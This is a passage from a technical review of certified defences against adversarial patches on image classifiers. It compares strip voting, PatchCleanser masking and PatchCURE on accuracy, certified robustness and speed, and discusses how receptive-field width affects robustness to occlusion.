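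An image $w$ pixels wide has $w$ vertical strips, because strips that run past one edge continue at the other. A patch of width $m$ touches at most $m + s - 1$ strips of width $s$. With strips 19 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch touches at most 50 strips, so the lead must exceed 100 votes.

Strips worked better than blocks, even though a patch touches a slightly larger share of the strips. On a 32×32 image, a 5×5 patch touches 25% of the 4-pixel-wide strips but only 22% of the 11×11 blocks, which show about as many pixels. In a test on handwritten digits, the classifier was substantially more accurate on strips than on blocks with slightly more pixels. A strip crosses the whole height of the image, so it probably catches some part of the object more often.

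For 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of images, with a clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) of 83.8%. The best earlier method had certified 30.3%. On ImageNet, they certified only 14%, with a clean accuracy of about 44%.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, replaced the ResNet that classified the strips with a vision transformer. On ImageNet, their largest model, ViT-B, certified 38.3% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image, with a clean accuracy of 69.3%. A transformer can also skip the tokens of the hidden area, which saves most of the computation. Starting strips at every tenth pixel instead of every pixel cut the time for 1,024 images from 31.5 seconds to 3.2, and the certified share fell only to 36.9%.

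Widening the strips from 19 to 37 pixels raised ViT-B's clean accuracy to 73.2% and reduced its robustness only slightly, to 38.2% certified accuracy. The patch then touches 68 strips instead of 50, but votes from wider strips are more often right, which nearly offset the effect of the additional affected strips.

### The cost of narrow fields

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, trained wide and narrow versions of the same two architectures. ViT-B divides a 224-pixel image into 14×14 tokens. To narrow it, they let tokens attend only to others in the same fixed group. The groups are identical in every layer, so the field doesn't grow with depth as it does with sliding windows. These are the ImageNet results without any defence:

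| Network | Region behind each feature (pixels) | Accuracy | Images per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | whole image | 83.7% | 192 |
| ViT-B, strips of 14×2 tokens | 224×32 | 79.4% | 195 |
| ViT-B, strips of 14×1 tokens | 224×16 | 77.4% | 190 |
| ViT-B, blocks of 2×2 tokens | 32×32 | 72.7% | 167 |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 80.1% | 296 |
| BagNet-45 | 45×45 | 74.7% | 185 |
| BagNet-33 | 33×33 | 73.0% | 192 |
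| BagNet-17 | 17×17 | 67.3% | 192 |

This test isolates the effect of width fairly well, because all versions of an architecture used the same training recipe. Narrowing the field to about 32 pixels lowered the transformer's score by 11 points and the convolutional network's by 7. However, the transformers started from weights pretrained with global attention, which may have put the narrow versions at a disadvantage.

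Training affects accuracy about as much as window width does. In the PatchGuard experiments, BagNet-17 had an accuracy of 56.5%, almost 11 points less than in the table, with windows of the same size. Ordinary ResNet-50s improved only from 76.1% to 80.1% over the same period, so early results overstate how much narrow receptive fields reduce accuracy.

### Hiding the patch

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certifies labels without narrow receptive fields. If a mask hides the whole patch, the network's input contains nothing from the attacker. Because the patch's location is unknown, the defence tries a set of masks chosen so that at least one must cover it. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, 36 masks of 64×64 pixels are enough.

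The certificate requires the network to label the clean image correctly under every pair of these masks. There are 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself, and two masks can hide 16% of the image. If the network passes this test, the following procedure returns the right label for any patched version:

1. Apply each mask on its own. One of them hides the patch and gives the right label, so if all 36 labels agree, they are right.
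2. If they disagree, take each mask whose label differs from the majority and add every second mask in turn. Accept its label if all the results agree.
3. If no label passes, return the majority label.

A wrong label can't pass the second step, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. If the right label is in the minority, it does pass, because once the first mask hides the patch, the network gives the right label under any second mask. If the right label is in the majority, no other label passes, so the third step returns the right label.

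The proof applies to networks with any receptive field, but it requires the image to contain enough evidence for the label whichever two squares the masks hide. The method certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended transformer. It certified 20.5% when the patch was 112 pixels wide and covered a quarter of the image. On a sample of 500 images, splitting the attacker's area into two 1% patches reduced the certified share from 63.2% to 45.8%.

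PatchCURE combines masking with narrow fields to save time. The early layers are narrow, so the patch corrupts only a limited block of features, and the masks cover features instead of pixels. Only the later layers then have to run again for every mask. In the fastest versions, the whole backbone is narrow and only a final average and a linear classifier run repeatedly. Xiang and colleagues compared these defences on one graphics processor, with a patch covering 2% of the image:

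| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 182 |
| Strips with ResNet (Levine and Feizi) | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177 |
| Strips with ViT-B (Salman and colleagues) | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| PatchCURE, BagNet-17 | 65.4% | 44.1% | 115 |
| PatchCURE, ViT-B with 14×1 strips | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182 |
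| PatchCleanser, ViT-B | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

Wide fields with masking give the best accuracy and the most certificates, but need about 90 times as much computation as an undefended transformer. Narrow fields run at nearly full speed, but their certified accuracy is 14 points lower.

PatchGuard and PatchCleanser also need an upper limit on the patch's size in advance, because that limit determines how much they delete or mask. Plain voting can choose a label without one, and the winning label's lead in votes then shows how large a patch the label can withstand.

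### Recent patch defences

PatchCleanser remains a standard of comparison. *CertMask* (2025) treats it as the state of the art and looks for a more efficient set of masks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's double masking to classifiers that give an image several labels. *MRCert* (2026) uses PatchCURE as its masking baseline and aims to certify images that may already contain a patch, whereas PatchCleanser's test requires a clean image with a known label.

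*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the right label stays among the top $k$. It certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of samples even against patches 96 pixels wide. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the guarantee is weaker when $k$ is above 1.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) shows how much masking depends on training. A wide field lets a network use the visible part of a masked sign, but the network has to learn to do so. On German traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image, the original PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of test images with a ResNet-50. After training with masks, the same defence certified 60.0%. A second convolutional network went from 1.7% to 53.5%. Each result comes from a single training run and 2,000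 test images, but the gains are too large for this to matter much. Against real patches, the defence without mask training did slightly worse than no defence, because the network misread signs with a masked area.

### Do wide fields tolerate occlusion better?

Vision transformers often handle partly hidden images better than convolutional networks do. Their global attention may explain this, but the evidence is mixed because few comparisons change only the width of the receptive field.

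Salman and colleagues trained transformers and ResNets of similar size on images with only a 19-pixel strip visible. ViT-S was up to 12 points more accurate on such images than ResNet-50. It also certified more images against a 2% patch than the much larger Wide ResNet-101-2 (31.6% against 28.1%), so size doesn't explain the difference. The training recipe might explain it, because they held the smoothing parameters fixed but other training settings may have differed. ViT-S was also already 3.8 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on intact images.

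PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is also an occlusion test, since it counts the images that a network labels correctly under every pair of masks:

| Network | Accuracy with the defence | Correct under every pair of masks | Share retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 83.9% | 62.1% | 74% |
| ResMLP | 79.4% | 53.8% | 68% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 53.0% | 65% |

Xiang and colleagues started from publicly available weights, so the models were not matched in size or training. ViT-B has more than three times as many weights as the ResNet. ResMLP, which has no attention but mixes information across the whole image in every layer, is much closer to the ResNet in size, and its advantage over the ResNet is smaller, at three points. This suggests that a wide receptive field contributes little on its own.

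The PatchCURE results support the same conclusion. With blocks of 32×32 pixels, the narrow transformer certified 46.8% of images, compared with 42.2% for BagNet-33, although their clean accuracies were almost equal. Neither backbone has wide attention, so that can't explain the transformer's advantage. The patch does reach slightly fewer of the transformer's features (8% against 11%). The transformer is also larger, and it was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, which is useful preparation for a masking defence.

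Brendel and Bethge tested convolutional networks by covering the most informative 8×8 squares of an image one after another. VGG-16, an older design, lost confidence fastest, while deeper networks such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 were more robust. The number of weights doesn't explain the difference, since VGG-16 has the most of the three. But the networks also differ in depth, skip connections and overall accuracy, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the receptive field.

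A second test by Brendel and Bethge measured how these networks combine distant evidence. They covered several squares of an image, first one at a time and then all together. If a network adds up local evidence, the separate effects sum to the joint effect. The effects nearly summed in VGG-16 when the squares were more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions. VGG-16's scores also had a correlation of 0.88 with those of BagNet-33. A network with a wide theoretical field can thus still behave much like one that adds up evidence from small windows.

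### Which width for which threat

Suppose a label's score is the average brightness of either a 32×32 region or a whole 224×224 grey image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The largest possible change in the score, or the typical change for random noise, depends on the threat:

| Change to the image | Average of 32×32 pixels | Average of 224×224 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total $\ell_2$ change of 1 | 0.031 | 0.0045 |
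| Every pixel by at most 2/255 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 |
| Independent noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.0031 | 0.00045 |
| One 32×32 patch anywhere | 1 | 0.020 |
| Any change outside the 32×32 region | 0 | 0.98 |

Wide dependence makes an average less sensitive to independent noise because errors in many pixels cancel. This argument doesn't extend to blur or fog, which alter neighbouring pixels together. The comparisons above didn't test such corruptions or networks with large kernels, so they don't support a preference for narrow or wide dependence.

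Neither narrow nor wide dependence is clearly more robust to small deliberate perturbations. As in the earlier linear example, spreading the dependence over more pixels helps under an $\ell_2$ budget but not under a per-pixel limit. Global attention did not protect vision transformers from AutoAttack.

For natural occlusion, the evidence favours networks that use a wide area of the image and are trained on masked images. The traffic-sign results suggest that the training matters more.

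To resist adversarial patches, a classifier should base its label on the whole image, so that no single region decides it, while limiting how many features a patch can corrupt. Window voting does this by using features with small receptive fields and combining their votes across the image. Masking uses features with large receptive fields and removes the patch before the network processes the image. Masking currently certifies more images, but small receptive fields remain the better choice when a system has to process images at full speed.

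The case for narrow dependence is strongest when a network labels every pixel and the attacker alters a distant part of the scene. In the attacks by Nakka and Salzmann, the vulnerable networks were those that gathered context from far away. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) studies patch attacks on this task. If the network is strictly local, a guarantee follows without voting or masking, because a patch of width $m$ can change at most $(m + r - 1)^2$ labels when each label depends on a field of width $r$. With ten 3×3 convolutions, $r$ is 21, so a 32-pixel patch can change at most 2,704 of the 65,536 labels in a 256×256 image, or 4%. With a field of 505 pixels, like that of the ResNet trained on CamVid, the bound exceeds the number of labels in the image and so guarantees nothing.
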